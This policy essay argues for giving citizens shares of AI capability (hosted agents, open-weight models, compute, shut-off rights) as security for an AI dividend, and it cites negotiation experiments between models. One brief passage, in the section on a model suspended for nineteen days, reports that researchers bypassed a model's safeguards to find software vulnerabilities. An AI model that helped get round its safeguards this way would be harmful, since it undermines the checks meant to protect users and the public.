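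An AI dividend is subject to the commitment problem. Suppose a government introduces one during a wave of layoffs, while it still needs human police and the unemployed can protest in large numbers. Ten years later it has automated the police and no longer has that reason to pay the dividend. Citizens should have expected this when they accepted it. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of how capitalism survives its crises, describes the welfare state as a "commitment technology" because votes and constitutional social rights keep promises in force after the danger has passed. This works only as long as someone can enforce the constitution.

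An asset can outlast the threat that prompted its transfer, because the recipients don't need further payments. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the land reforms in South Korea and Taiwan, which they attribute partly to fear of communist revolution. South Korea redistributed half its farmland under its 1949 reform, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Both stayed relatively equal for decades. Land was well suited to such a transfer because farmers could work it themselves, whereas chips in somebody else's building may be much easier to take back.

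### A lasting threat may bring money without votes

Neither South Korea nor Taiwan became a democracy until much later. This fits an awkward implication of the theory. If people can always threaten their rulers, they can trust the rulers to keep paying them, so the rulers can keep them quiet without giving them votes. Citizens with a permanent right to shut down data centres would be in this position, and might receive a reliable income from a government they could not remove.

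Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why Germany introduced a welfare state long before it became a real democracy in 1919. Germany had a consistently strong labour movement and, in the late nineteenth century, the largest left-wing party in Europe. *Crisis without Collapse* recounts that Chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the party he was trying to outbid. Britain and France had weaker socialist parties at the time and extended the vote further.

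Comparing a few countries cannot settle the matter, but Russia offers a larger test. In 1864 the tsar created elected local councils, called zemstva, that could levy taxes and fund schools and health care. The law fixed how many seats peasants would have in each district. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) finds that peasants received fewer seats where peasant unrest had been more frequent between 1851 and 1863. To check that unrest was the cause, the researchers used differences in unrest that came from the history of serfdom and from religious divisions, and found much the same result.

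The next test by Castañeda Dower and colleagues went against the theory. If unrest made rulers' promises credible, it should have helped rural schooling most in districts without a zemstvo, where peasants had no seats to rely on. Instead, the relationship between unrest and schooling was more negative there. The tsar's government may have withheld seats from restless peasants for some other reason, such as fear of how they would use those seats.

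Other studies suggest the opposite. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) estimated leaders' risks of facing revolutions and coups, and found that leaders liberalise when the threat from the masses is greater. The findings may be compatible, because a high risk today can be temporary or permanent. As Castañeda Dower and colleagues point out, rulers under immediate pressure also pay more and repress more, so evidence that rulers reform in years of high threat does not show whether people who always pose a threat are given more votes or fewer.

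*Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on Acemoglu and Robinson's correction to their formal argument, notes that they also had to correct its central proposition. The exact cut-off in their original model therefore deserves little weight. But the effect has the same direction in a version by Castañeda Dower and colleagues, in which rulers can grant any amount of representation instead of all or none.

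Two assumptions limit what the model implies for a capability share. The first is that votes, once granted, cannot be taken away, so the model cannot show whether shut-off rights would help people keep a democracy they already had. The second is that citizens want only income, whereas real people could refuse to restart the machines until the government held an election. A designer can allow for this by letting citizens use a shut-off right when the government cancels elections or ignores court rulings, as well as when it misses payments. If the right covers only missed payments, a government can avoid a shut-off by continuing to pay.

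Rulers may also refuse to share capability because of what people could do with it later. In *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, Paine (2024) models a ruler who can offer the opposition temporary payments or a lasting concession that also strengthens it. If the opposition cannot promise to restrain itself, the ruler may prefer to fight now, before the concession shifts power. In Chad in 1979, warring parties divided the presidency, vice-presidency and defence ministry. The defence minister used his troops to attack the government, and had won by 1982.

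Paine shows that strengthening the opposition can also protect a deal, because people who can defend what they received are harder to cheat. This suggests that a capability share should give citizens powers that are strong enough to punish reneging but of little use for taking everything else. The right to stop a tenth of the country's data centres fits that description better than control over a tenth of its armed drones.

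### Why not give people cash and let them buy capability?

Trammell and Ho take seriously the objection that anyone with a large enough dividend could rent a server, buy chips or invest in an AI company. People could put their basic income into bonds, ordinary shares, slightly more expensive shares with voting rights, or something tangible such as a family farm, or they could spend it all and trust that the next payment would arrive. Someone who urgently needs an operation would probably prefer the money to a share of a data centre, and a scheme that distributes only capability overrides that choice.

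Present ownership gives some support to one of Trammell and Ho's three reasons for overriding it, the worry that people would save too little. According to figures that Growiec and colleagues cite, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and above 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares. But many people own no shares because they have nothing left to invest, and a generous dividend would change that. People may also be right to trust the payments, in which case saving little would not be a mistake that the scheme needs to prevent.

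The more persuasive reason is that one person's control over capital can protect other people. In the second case above, citizens' capacity raises their settlement from 3.5 to 19.5. Imagine that a hundred citizens each hold a hundredth of that capacity, negotiate together and divide the settlement equally. Each person's capacity adds 0.16 to the total, but someone who never bought any would lose only 0.0016, because all hundred would share the loss. In a country of millions, hardly anyone would buy capacity to strengthen everyone's bargaining position, so people would buy it only if they had their own use for it.

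Most democracies ban vote selling for a similar reason. A single vote is worth little to its owner, but if enough people sold theirs, the buyer would rule everyone. The same reasoning suggests that a state that hands out capability should restrict its resale. Larger cash payments would not solve the problem, because they would make capability affordable without giving people much reason to buy and keep it for everyone else's sake.

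Trammell and Ho's remaining reason is economies of scale. Only large investors can buy into some private companies, and a public fund could vote its shares as a block, which millions of small shareholders would struggle to do. This supports buying shares collectively more than it supports individual control. A fund that buys for everyone is efficient because one body manages it, but a government that wanted to renegotiate would need to capture only that body.

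Cash also buys only what owners are willing to sell. A company might sell bonds or non-voting shares but refuse to sell the right to stop its machines, because that would weaken its position in later bargaining. A law could require companies to offer such rights, but lawmakers would have to pass it while they could still impose it. People would also have to buy the capability before the dividend stopped.

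An income guarantee might even weaken people's leverage sooner. Liu, in *Beyond Redistribution*, argues that firms will automate more aggressively if they know the state will support the workers they displace. This is plausible where strikes and public anger currently slow automation, but less convincing where firms can already dismiss workers cheaply, because the state's support then saves them little. Liu also notes that an equity fund proposed by Sam Altman was projected to pay each person only 13,500 dollars a year after ten years. That would help with bills but leave little for buying compute.

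A country could combine the approaches. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests taxing AI services and returning the revenue to people as rebates, as well as an arrangement to give people leverage like workers' power to withhold labour. The rebates would pay for food and rent, and the leverage would make it harder to stop them.

### The case that transfers would continue anyway

Trammell and Ho point to the support that rich countries already give disabled and elderly people, and explain how such an arrangement could sustain itself without the recipients being useful. If one rich person evades tax, the others in effect organise against him, because their taxes fund the courts that make him pay. They keep contributing because the system would punish them too if they stopped.

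Acemoglu and Robinson's work gives the idea some formal support. Their main results assume that people respond only to present circumstances. In an appendix, they let behaviour depend on what each side did in the past. This makes promises more credible, so the elite can buy off a revolution with payments even when threats are somewhat rarer. If threats are rare enough, however, the elite can prevent a revolution only by extending the vote.

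Existing transfers show that a group can do well without leverage of its own, as long as people with leverage want to protect it. Disabled people, for instance, have relatives who work and vote. A dividend for a whole population without paid work would need similar protectors, who might be owners with poor relatives, officials with a sense of duty, or a foreign government that insists on a treaty. If nearly all the income goes to a few thousand families, there may be too few protectors, and those families can coordinate to pay less.

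Trammell and Ho acknowledge this fragility. The same logic could sustain voluntary gifts from the owners of robots, but they know of nobody who proposes relying on such gifts, since a shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could end them. A tax is more secure than a gift because courts and officials enforce it. But if the owners come to control the courts and officials, paying the tax becomes effectively voluntary.

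Recipients who can vote should be able to protect themselves, as pensioners do today. But taxation is part of what ties a government to its voters. Huang and Manning warn that when people's taxes no longer fund the state, "no taxation without representation" turns into "no representation without taxation". Cheaper persuasion could also weaken the vote. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs a majority for its policies and can pay to change people's opinions. In the model, changing many minds costs disproportionately more than changing a few. The elite shifts opinion only as far as an even split, and only if the policy is worth more to it than the persuasion costs.

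Applied to a dividend, the model suggests that 52 per cent support would offer little protection, while 80 per cent would be much harder to overturn. Cheaper AI persuasion would weaken that protection, and larger savings from ending the dividend would make a bigger campaign worthwhile. Kunievsky's results are purely theoretical, and they change when two rival elites take turns in power. Each may then try to push opinion so far towards its own side that the other cannot easily win it back, which might make a dividend safer if one of them strongly supported it.

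### When an income share is enough

A dividend is enough while people have other leverage over whoever pays it. If a country has automated its offices but still needs nurses, electricians and police officers, those workers can defend everyone's payments, provided they receive them too. Cash is also easier to administer than a share of capability, and people can choose how to use it. But the leverage has to last as long as the payments are meant to, so a thirty-year scheme should not depend on a nursing shortage that robots might end in five years.

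An income share can also be enough after full automation if someone independent of the payer can enforce it. A court order is of little use if the people who carry it out work for the government that ignored it. Enforcement would be more credible if officers loyal to the constitution still controlled the police, or if an outside body held assets that it had to pay out whenever the government defaulted. The dividend should also rise automatically with income from capital, because a fixed sum could shrink to a tiny part of a fast-growing economy even if it were always paid in full.

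Income may also be the better choice when, as in the third case, owners can easily replace the machines that citizens control or few holders would act together. Giving citizens equipment then adds little to a promise of income and may cost more. An agreement that gives people 20 for ten years may do more for them than control over capacity that earns them 4.75.

When a promise is fairly reliable but not certain, a smaller capability share can serve as security for it. Half of the capacity in the second case would be worth 7.5 to citizens alone, and losing it would reduce the owners' disagreement payoff to 85.5. Citizens could rent it to the owners while the dividend of 20 arrived and withdraw it if the payments stopped. They could then defend an income of 11, compared with 3.5 if they had only the promise. If the promise had an 80 per cent chance of holding, this security would raise their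 average income from 16.7 to 18.2, before the cost of providing it.

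## Choose what to distribute: agents, models, compute or shut-off rights

As security for a dividend, a state could give each citizen an agent that runs on a company's servers, a copy of an open-weight model, a claim on some compute, or the right to stop a piece of productive equipment. These options give people different powers, and each leaves someone else able to interfere with its use.

### A personal agent on a provider's servers

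A hosted agent is the easiest capability to distribute, because the user needs only a phone, an account and an internet connection. A tenant facing a rent increase could ask her agent to look up comparable rents, check whether the notice was lawful, write to the landlord and find neighbours who had received the same notice. She would get much of the help that a richer tenant buys from a lawyer. But the agent runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can read her instructions, change the model overnight, restrict what it will do or close her account, and a government can order the provider to do any of these things.

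Access to an agent does not guarantee its loyalty. A loyal agent follows its user's instructions and protects her interests even when the provider, an advertiser or the state would prefer otherwise. The tenant's agent would be disloyal if it recommended a removal firm because the firm paid the provider a commission, or if it told the landlord's agent how much she could afford. Testers could check for disloyalty by setting tasks in which the user's interests conflict with someone else's, such as cancelling a subscription to the provider's own service. The law could help by banning commissions, imposing a duty of confidentiality like a lawyer's, and letting users move their agent's memory to a competing provider.

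In *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that each person's agent should be trained on what that person knows. They borrow the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that much useful knowledge exists only in scattered pieces, such as a resident's sense that the neighbours want a coffee shop. They think a general model tends towards a bland average of what is online. A personal model might represent its user much better, but it would also contain an unusually complete record of her, so the case for keeping the model off a company's servers grows stronger as the agent improves.

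### When unequal agents negotiate

Even a loyal agent may get poor terms if the other side's agent is better. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate the prices of 50 real products, drawn from electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents had the retail price. The seller's agent also had an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget, which ranged from 20 per cent below the wholesale cost to 20 per cent above the retail price. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds.

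OpenAI's o3 won the largest discounts as a buyer and gave the smallest as a seller, while the older GPT-3.5 was weakest in both roles. Within one family of models, those with more parameters got better deals as both buyers and sellers. But o3 closed fewer deals than average, and GPT-4.1 made more money overall, with 13.3 times the total profit of GPT-3.5. The toughest negotiator may therefore be a bad choice for someone who needs a deal quickly, such as a renter who has to find a flat within days.

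The seller's model affected discounts far more than the buyer's did. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the average discount differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyer's agents, while changing the seller's agent made a difference of up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. This is discouraging for a scheme that gives shoppers better agents. Part of the gap may exist because only the seller knew the wholesale cost. If so, a law requiring sellers to disclose costs might help buyers as much as a stronger model would.

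Some agents also failed their users in ways that had little to do with the opponent. Buyers' agents sometimes exceeded their budgets or paid more than the retail price. Those with large budgets settled sooner, even though they were instructed to get the lowest price possible, so a user who told her agent she had money to spare could end up paying more.

Better models make fewer serious bargaining mistakes. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, the weakest tier of models accepted loss-making contracts in 22.4 per cent of negotiations where delay reduced the value of a deal, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and none for the flagship models. Model families also differed in whether their deals favoured sellers or buyers, and changing the prompts about patience did not remove the difference. A buyer whose agent came from a family that favoured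 sellers would start every purchase at a slight disadvantage.

A field trial found smaller gaps, but it used real goods and owners. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed employees about what they wanted to trade, their asking prices and their preferred negotiating style. Each employee then got a custom agent, which posted offers and haggled in a Slack channel. The agents made deals without consulting the employees, who stepped back in only to swap the items, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls.

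The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes an experiment that participants did not know about at first. Anthropic ran four versions of a market of AI agents. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50 per cent chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 employees took part and the deals were worth just over 4,000 dollars in total. Opus agents closed about two more deals each than Haiku agents, earned 2.68 dollars more per item as sellers and paid 2.45 dollars less as buyers. The average deal was worth about 22 dollars, so each price gap was more than a tenth of the price. People with the weaker agent did not clearly notice that they were doing worse. An insurer's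 agent negotiating with a patient might press its advantage harder than these agents did when colleagues traded unwanted belongings.

A basic public agent could therefore protect people from ruinous contracts, even if rich people had better agents. Narrowing the remaining gap between agents would be harder. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: baseline services for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Matching agents by ability might work in a market with many sellers, but a tenant cannot choose a landlord's agent, and nobody can choose the tax office's. People may not notice that their agent is weak, so an independent body would also have to test agents and publish the results.

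All these experiments concern how two sides divide the gains from a deal. A better agent can win its user more of those gains, but it doesn't change what either side would have without a deal. In the earlier example where citizens had only a promise, a perfect negotiator could have raised their settlement from 3.5 to at most 5. For citizens who have lost their leverage as workers, agents will probably be more useful for exposing abuse and organising people than for negotiating.

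### An open-weight model

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it privately, modify it and keep using it after its developer has gone bankrupt. They don't need an account, so no provider can cut them off by closing one. A tenants' association could train such a model on local housing law and years of members' letters without any provider seeing the files.

The association would still need electricity, software, a computer with enough memory and someone who could repair the system. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on national control of AI, points out that a locally hosted model may still depend on foreign chips, programming tools or updates. And if the landlord's website and the court's filing system accept only agents from approved companies, a private model cannot submit a complaint, however well it writes one.

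Open weights mainly help people meet their own needs, but they can also help people get better terms from a supplier they still use. Suppose a hosted model is worth $100 a month to an accountant, and her own model would be worth $70 a month after paying for hardware and power. She would pay at most $30 a month for the hosted one. Being able to run a model at home can hold down prices even for people who never do it, as long as downloadable models do not fall too far behind the best hosted ones.

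Sam Altman said in October 2026 that home computers waste scarce memory because people use them 5 per cent of the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO says it's 'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM*. Data centres can keep the same memory in use. Tom's Hardware notes that he was defending his company's business model, since people who can run AI at home may pay for fewer subscriptions.

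He is right that idle hardware is expensive. If twenty households each used a machine 5 per cent of the time, and never at the same moment, one machine could serve them all. But a household that buys its own machine is also paying for independence, as a hospital does when it buys a generator that rarely runs. *The Intelligence Curse* makes a historical case for accepting some of this cost. It argues that if personal computers had never caught on, computing would have continued to strengthen large companies and bureaucracies. The households could also share one server through a cooperative, which would avoid most of the hardware cost without handing control to a distant company.

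### From a slice of GPT-7 to a stake in the company

A claim on compute might be a credit for a company's AI service, reserved hours on particular chips, or part-ownership of a cooperative's machines. With a credit, the company decides what each unit buys. Reserved hours let the holder choose what to run, but whoever operates the building can still cut the power. Members of a cooperative also control the building, but they have to buy electricity and replacement parts. In every case, the holder needs a model to run and enough technical help to use it.

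Altman's proposals show how hard it can be to tell these arrangements apart. *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) proposed taxing companies and land to share the wealth that AI would create. In May 2024 he suggested a universal basic compute, which would share out the capacity of "GPT-7", a future OpenAI model, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* quotes his reason: "You own like part of the productivity." A share of one company's model sounds closer to a service credit than to ownership of chips, but TechSpot notes that he gave no further details.

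By 2026 Altman had moved to the looser idea of collective ownership. Weeks reports that an OpenAI policy paper that April proposed a public wealth fund and a "Right to AI" comparable to access to electricity. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reports that by July Altman was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give 5 per cent of their equity to American sovereign funds.

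None of these statements offers people hardware of their own. Altman has also described intelligence as a utility that "people buy … from us on a meter". *You don't hate him enough*, a hostile Windows Central column, pairs that line with his remarks on home memory.

Weeks objects that nobody can pay rent with compute, and that a stake designed by a company turns citizens into customers. Voters can replace the legislature that sets a cash benefit, but not a company's board. This is a good argument against credits that a company controls, but a weaker one against a data centre owned by a city or cooperative, where residents or members can replace the management.

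Shares are easier to value and distribute than compute. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* ("The sovereign wealth fund that the United States needs"), put Altman's proposed 5 per cent stake in six companies at about 800 billion dollars. That is roughly 3,000 dollars for each American adult. They criticise the plan because the fund would gradually use up its capital. Selling shares to pay people would also reduce citizens' leverage, because the fund would lose any votes attached to those shares.

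Other American proposals from the autumn of 2026 also involve shares. *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026) describes Anthropic's plan to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, Elon Musk's promise of one SpaceX share for every American child, and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would take a one-time 50 per cent stake in major AI companies. A 50 per cent stake could give the public real control if it carried votes, but one share per child would not, even if the share became far more valuable.

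### How much compute each person would get

One large data centre would provide very little compute per person if it were shared among all American adults. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. The United States has 269.8 million adults, according to the census figure that Diamandis cites. Dividing the site's power equally among them would give each about 3.5 watts, roughly enough for a small LED bulb.

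Over a day, 3.5 watts adds up to 84 watt-hours. If an AI chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, each adult could run one chip for 3.4 minutes a day. That would be 5 minutes if a chip drew 1 kilowatt and 2.5 minutes if it drew 2. People would get less time whenever the site ran below full power.

In the same October interview, Altman gave an example in which building a gigawatt of computing capacity and running it for five years costs 70 billion dollars, according to *Сэм Альтман рассказал, как OpenAI собирается автоматизировать строительство дата-центров* (2026), a Russian news report. At that price, 70 dollars a watt, the allotment of 3.5 watts would cost 245 dollars over five years, or 49 dollars a year. If the cost per gigawatt fell to the 20 billion dollars that Altman would prefer, the same money would buy about 12 watts.

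| Compute shared among American adults | Watts each | Time on one 1.5-kilowatt chip each day |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (946 megawatts) | 3.5 | 3.4 minutes |
| Ten sites of that size | 35 | 34 minutes |
| What 800 billion dollars would build and run for five years (11.4 gigawatts) | 42 | 41 minutes |

The last row optimistically assumes that the state could sell Altman's proposed equity stake for its full estimated value, but selling so many shares would push the price down.

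A few minutes of chip time may be enough for ordinary errands, since one chip can serve many people's requests at once. It is far too little to train a competitive model, and nobody would notice if one person withdrew their share.

### Why pooling matters more than individual allotments

Colossus 2 could power about 630,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each, or one for every 428 adults. If a large model needed eight chips, one person's allotment would run it for 25 seconds a day, while about 3,400 adults could pool their allotments to run it all day. A town with 43,000 adults would have 100 chips. It could afford a technician and a lawyer, and could use the chips overnight for work that residents did not need immediately.

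Pooling also lets people withhold their compute collectively. A customer that rents capacity from a million people would not care if one left, but it would have to respond if they all left together. Before threatening to leave, the pool would have to find out how many spare machines its customers had.

A single national pool of compute would be as easy to capture as a single public fund. If the compute were split among thirty regional cooperatives, each would serve about 9 million adults and hold about 32 megawatts, which is plenty for running large models. A government would have to take over many of them to remove most of the citizens' leverage. The cooperatives would need an agreed way to act together, and members would need the power to dismiss managers who made private deals.

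Existing public programmes pool compute to give researchers, start-ups and similar applicants computing time, not to preserve citizens' bargaining power. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* gives two examples, the European Union's EuroHPC AI Factories and the US National AI Research Resource. These programmes show that public bodies can share scarce machines under common rules, but they give citizens no allotment of compute to withdraw and no say in a shutdown.

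*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* also warns against adopting half of a scheme. Open weights without public compute leave power with the owners of the chips. A public cooperative that has compute but can offer only closed models becomes another gatekeeper. The paper suggests requiring such cooperatives to provide open-weight models, or sharing compute between institutions under open licences. It does not test whether a partial scheme can be worse than none, but a town that spent its whole budget on chips and licensed its only model from one company would have little choice when the licence came up for renewal.

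Changing supplier can be difficult even for a government. Tran notes that leaving a cloud provider may involve rewriting applications, moving large datasets, replacing identity and monitoring services, rebuilding customised models and retraining staff. A public-compute programme could rehearse this by moving one service to another supplier every year. If the move takes nine months, the programme can't credibly threaten to leave within a week.

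### A shut-off right over productive equipment

A shut-off right is the closest replacement for a strike. The holder doesn't need to run a model or find customers, but the machine must produce something that another party wants. Trammell and Ho's version would even let owners destroy equipment, though they warn that poorly designed destruction mechanisms in critical infrastructure would carry immense risks. They leave open how a shutdown would work in practice, and much of the right's value depends on that.

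**Activation.** Machines could run until their owners told them to stop, or only while their owners kept renewing permission. If stopping the machines required an order, a government could protect production by shutting down the phone network so that owners couldn't send one. A government would have less reason to do this if the machines needed renewed permission, because the shutdown would eventually stop them. But a storm that cut communications could stop them too. A thirty-day permit would prevent most such accidents, though a deliberate stop could then take up to a month to take effect.

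Engineers would have to put the device where the operator could not bypass it, perhaps inside the chips or their power supply. Owners could test it with surprise drills. Switching every machine off for one hour a year would reduce its running time by about 0.01 per cent. Restarting should also require the owners' approval; otherwise a government could seize the building and switch everything back on.

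A temporary stop is usually a more credible threat than destruction, because the owners do not permanently lose their source of income. They can stop the machines for an hour, then for a day if nobody negotiates. Exempting machines that serve hospitals or water systems would be sensible, but it would tempt operators to run their most profitable work on those machines. The law could limit exempt capacity and let inspectors check what runs on it.

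**Coordination.** Each chip would have 428 owners, so somebody has to decide how many must agree before it stops. Suppose the rule is a majority, and the owners who want a stoppage are spread randomly among the chips. Almost no chips would stop if 40 per cent of owners nationwide wanted a stoppage, and almost all would if 60 per cent did. At 60 per cent, the operator could keep an average chip running by winning over 43 of the 257 owners who wanted to stop it.

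A proportional rule would let each owner shut off their own share of the machine's capacity. If 40 per cent of owners did so, production would fall by 40 per cent, and bribing one owner would restore only that person's share. But the first people to stop would lose income without having much effect. Conditional pledges could reduce this problem by letting owners agree to stop only once a quarter of all owners had made the same promise, so nobody would have to go first. Citizens' agents could collect the pledges, and a common fund could replace some of the lost rent, as strike pay replaces wages.

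**Accidental and coerced use.** A thief might steal an owner's phone, or a violent partner might force her to order a stop. If a stop requires a quarter of all owners, one stolen phone cannot trigger it. Secret pledges would also help, because someone who pledged under threat could cancel later without the person who threatened them knowing. The organisers should still publish the total number of pledges, since a government will not make concessions to a movement whose size it cannot see.

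A two-day delay would give owners time to cancel forged orders, but it would also give ministers time to move work to other data centres or arrest the organisers. One compromise is to allow stops of up to an hour immediately and delay only longer ones.

Hackers, rival companies and foreign states would all have reasons to sabotage a system that could stop a large part of the economy. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint, Altman predicted that people using AI to examine existing software would find many more serious flaws than they expected. The Russian report adds that he saw hardware flaws as a separate threat. A voting threshold would not stop an attacker who could forge orders from every owner.

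If the devices used several unrelated designs, one flaw would be less likely to stop everything. Regional systems could have separate keys, and owners' representatives could keep a way to restart machines in person. These precautions cost money and add people who could make mistakes or take bribes. The operator might also quietly disable the device, or a government might stage an outage as a pretext to cancel the shut-off right. Independent inspectors would need access to the equipment and its records to tell a real stoppage from a fake one.

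### Combining the options

The town with 100 chips could combine several of these options. It might keep 40 chips for residents' agents, which would run on an open-weight model under a strict duty of confidentiality, and rent the other 60 to an AI company. Residents could recall the rented chips if the state stopped paying its dividend. One town's recall would be a small inconvenience, but a joint recall by hundreds of towns could be expensive. The agents would keep running on the town's other 40 chips during the dispute.

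| Option | What the holder can do | What else is necessary | Who can interfere | Leverage it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted personal agent | Get advice, negotiate, investigate and organise | An account, a connection and enforceable duties of loyalty | The provider, or a government that gives it orders | Exposure and coordination; better terms in individual deals |
| Open-weight model | Run and modify a private copy | Hardware, electricity, maintenance and access to other organisations' systems | Suppliers of parts and updates; websites that refuse unapproved agents | Self-provision and a limit on what suppliers can charge |
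| Personal claim on compute | Run a small amount of work, or resell the time | A usable model and technical help | The data-centre operator, and the issuer if the claim is a credit | Very little alone |
| Cooperative claim on compute | Run large models, serve members or withdraw capacity from customers | Shared rules, trained staff and a model that the members may run | Managers, power companies and equipment suppliers | Self-provision, and withholding if customers lack spare capacity |
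| Shut-off right | Stop equipment that someone else depends on | A device that the operator cannot bypass, and coordination among owners | Operators, hackers and governments | Withholding production, but no independent supply |

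## Check whether the share can be withdrawn, bought up or outpaced

The town with 100 chips could lose its leverage even if nobody repealed the scheme. A supplier could cut off something the chips need, a company could buy up the residents' claims, or everyone else's chips and models could improve while the town's stayed the same. A designer can check for each danger before launch and should repeat the checks regularly, because suppliers get new owners and models become outdated.

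### Trace what the share depends on

A check for withdrawal should trace the service from the user through the model's provider, the data centre, the chip maker, the electricity supply and the law, recording who could stop it at each step, on what grounds and with how much notice. It should then compare how long the service would take to replace with how long the holders could manage without it. For example, if the chips can't run without a cooling pump that takes six weeks to arrive, and a town can't manage that long without the service, the town needs a spare pump.

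Some of these losses would hurt much sooner than others. A provider can close an account in minutes, and a power company can cut a building's power at once. A chip maker that refuses to sell replacements does slower damage. If 5 per cent of the town's chips failed each year and it could buy no more, it would still have about 77 per cent of them after five years. But if the chips ran only while the maker kept renewing a licence, the maker could stop them all as quickly as a provider can close an account.

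The town's backup generator could be fairly small. In a dispute, residents would recall the chips they rent out, and the 40 chips that run their own agents draw only 60 kilowatts.

A new cooperative could own chips but be unable to get a grid connection to power them. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) reports that Texas halted new grid connections for data centres pending an audit, and that more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centres by August 2026. New York's statewide moratorium covers only very large ("hyperscale") sites, so it would probably spare a town with 100 chips. Other moratoriums could also exempt small community sites.

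### A model that disappeared for nineteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*.

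The suspension also reached people who bought access through other companies. Vercel, one such company, told its customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when the model would return. They could still use Anthropic's other models.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got the model back the next day.

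It came back with tighter limits. The new filter blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding, and an older model answered those instead. A designer should therefore ask how far someone could reduce a share, as well as whether they could end it.

Losing a model for nineteen days is a nuisance for a programmer who can switch to another. It could be much worse for citizens in a dispute with their government if the agents collecting their shut-off pledges all ran on that model. The town could reduce this risk by keeping an open-weight model installed and having residents' agents use it one day each month.

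Better identity checks might have kept the model available to Americans. A scheme for citizens would probably have such checks, since it has to know who is entitled to a share. But these checks would also let a government suspend one region or group without inconveniencing everyone else, so it would face less opposition. Applicants could prove they are entitled to a share without the operator keeping a list of who uses which account.

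### A supplier that changed its mind

The other case involves Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose between models from several companies. In June 2026, SpaceX, which also owns the AI company xAI, announced that it would buy Cursor for $60 billion. On 28 August, soon after the purchase closed, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models.

OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Its agreement with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. It proposed to end access on 12 November, giving 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. It would supply no new models in the meantime.

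Access to the existing models never ended. On 12 November OpenAI extended it without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with stronger protections over how SpaceX may use the models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor, by then called Grok Build, would also get OpenAI's GPT-6 family.

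OpenAI has not explained the reversal. Clubic repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue from a popular tool before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX may have hoped to sell data-centre capacity to OpenAI. SpaceX reportedly sells such capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. If the guesses are right, access survived because each company had something the other wanted. A citizens' cooperative that only buys from a provider would have less to offer.

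Cursor also had good alternatives. Its co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of its users' traffic, though users might have saved their hardest work for those models. Individual programmers could also get round the cut-off by connecting their own OpenAI accounts, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) notes that this would not work for autocomplete, background agents or automations. A cooperative should check that its fallback covers the functions members would need in a dispute.

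According to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026), Truell said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". A cooperative should put neutrality in its contracts instead of relying on a supplier's reputation. It could also copy OpenAI's clause and reserve the right to leave if the supplier changes owner.

### What a right to compute protects

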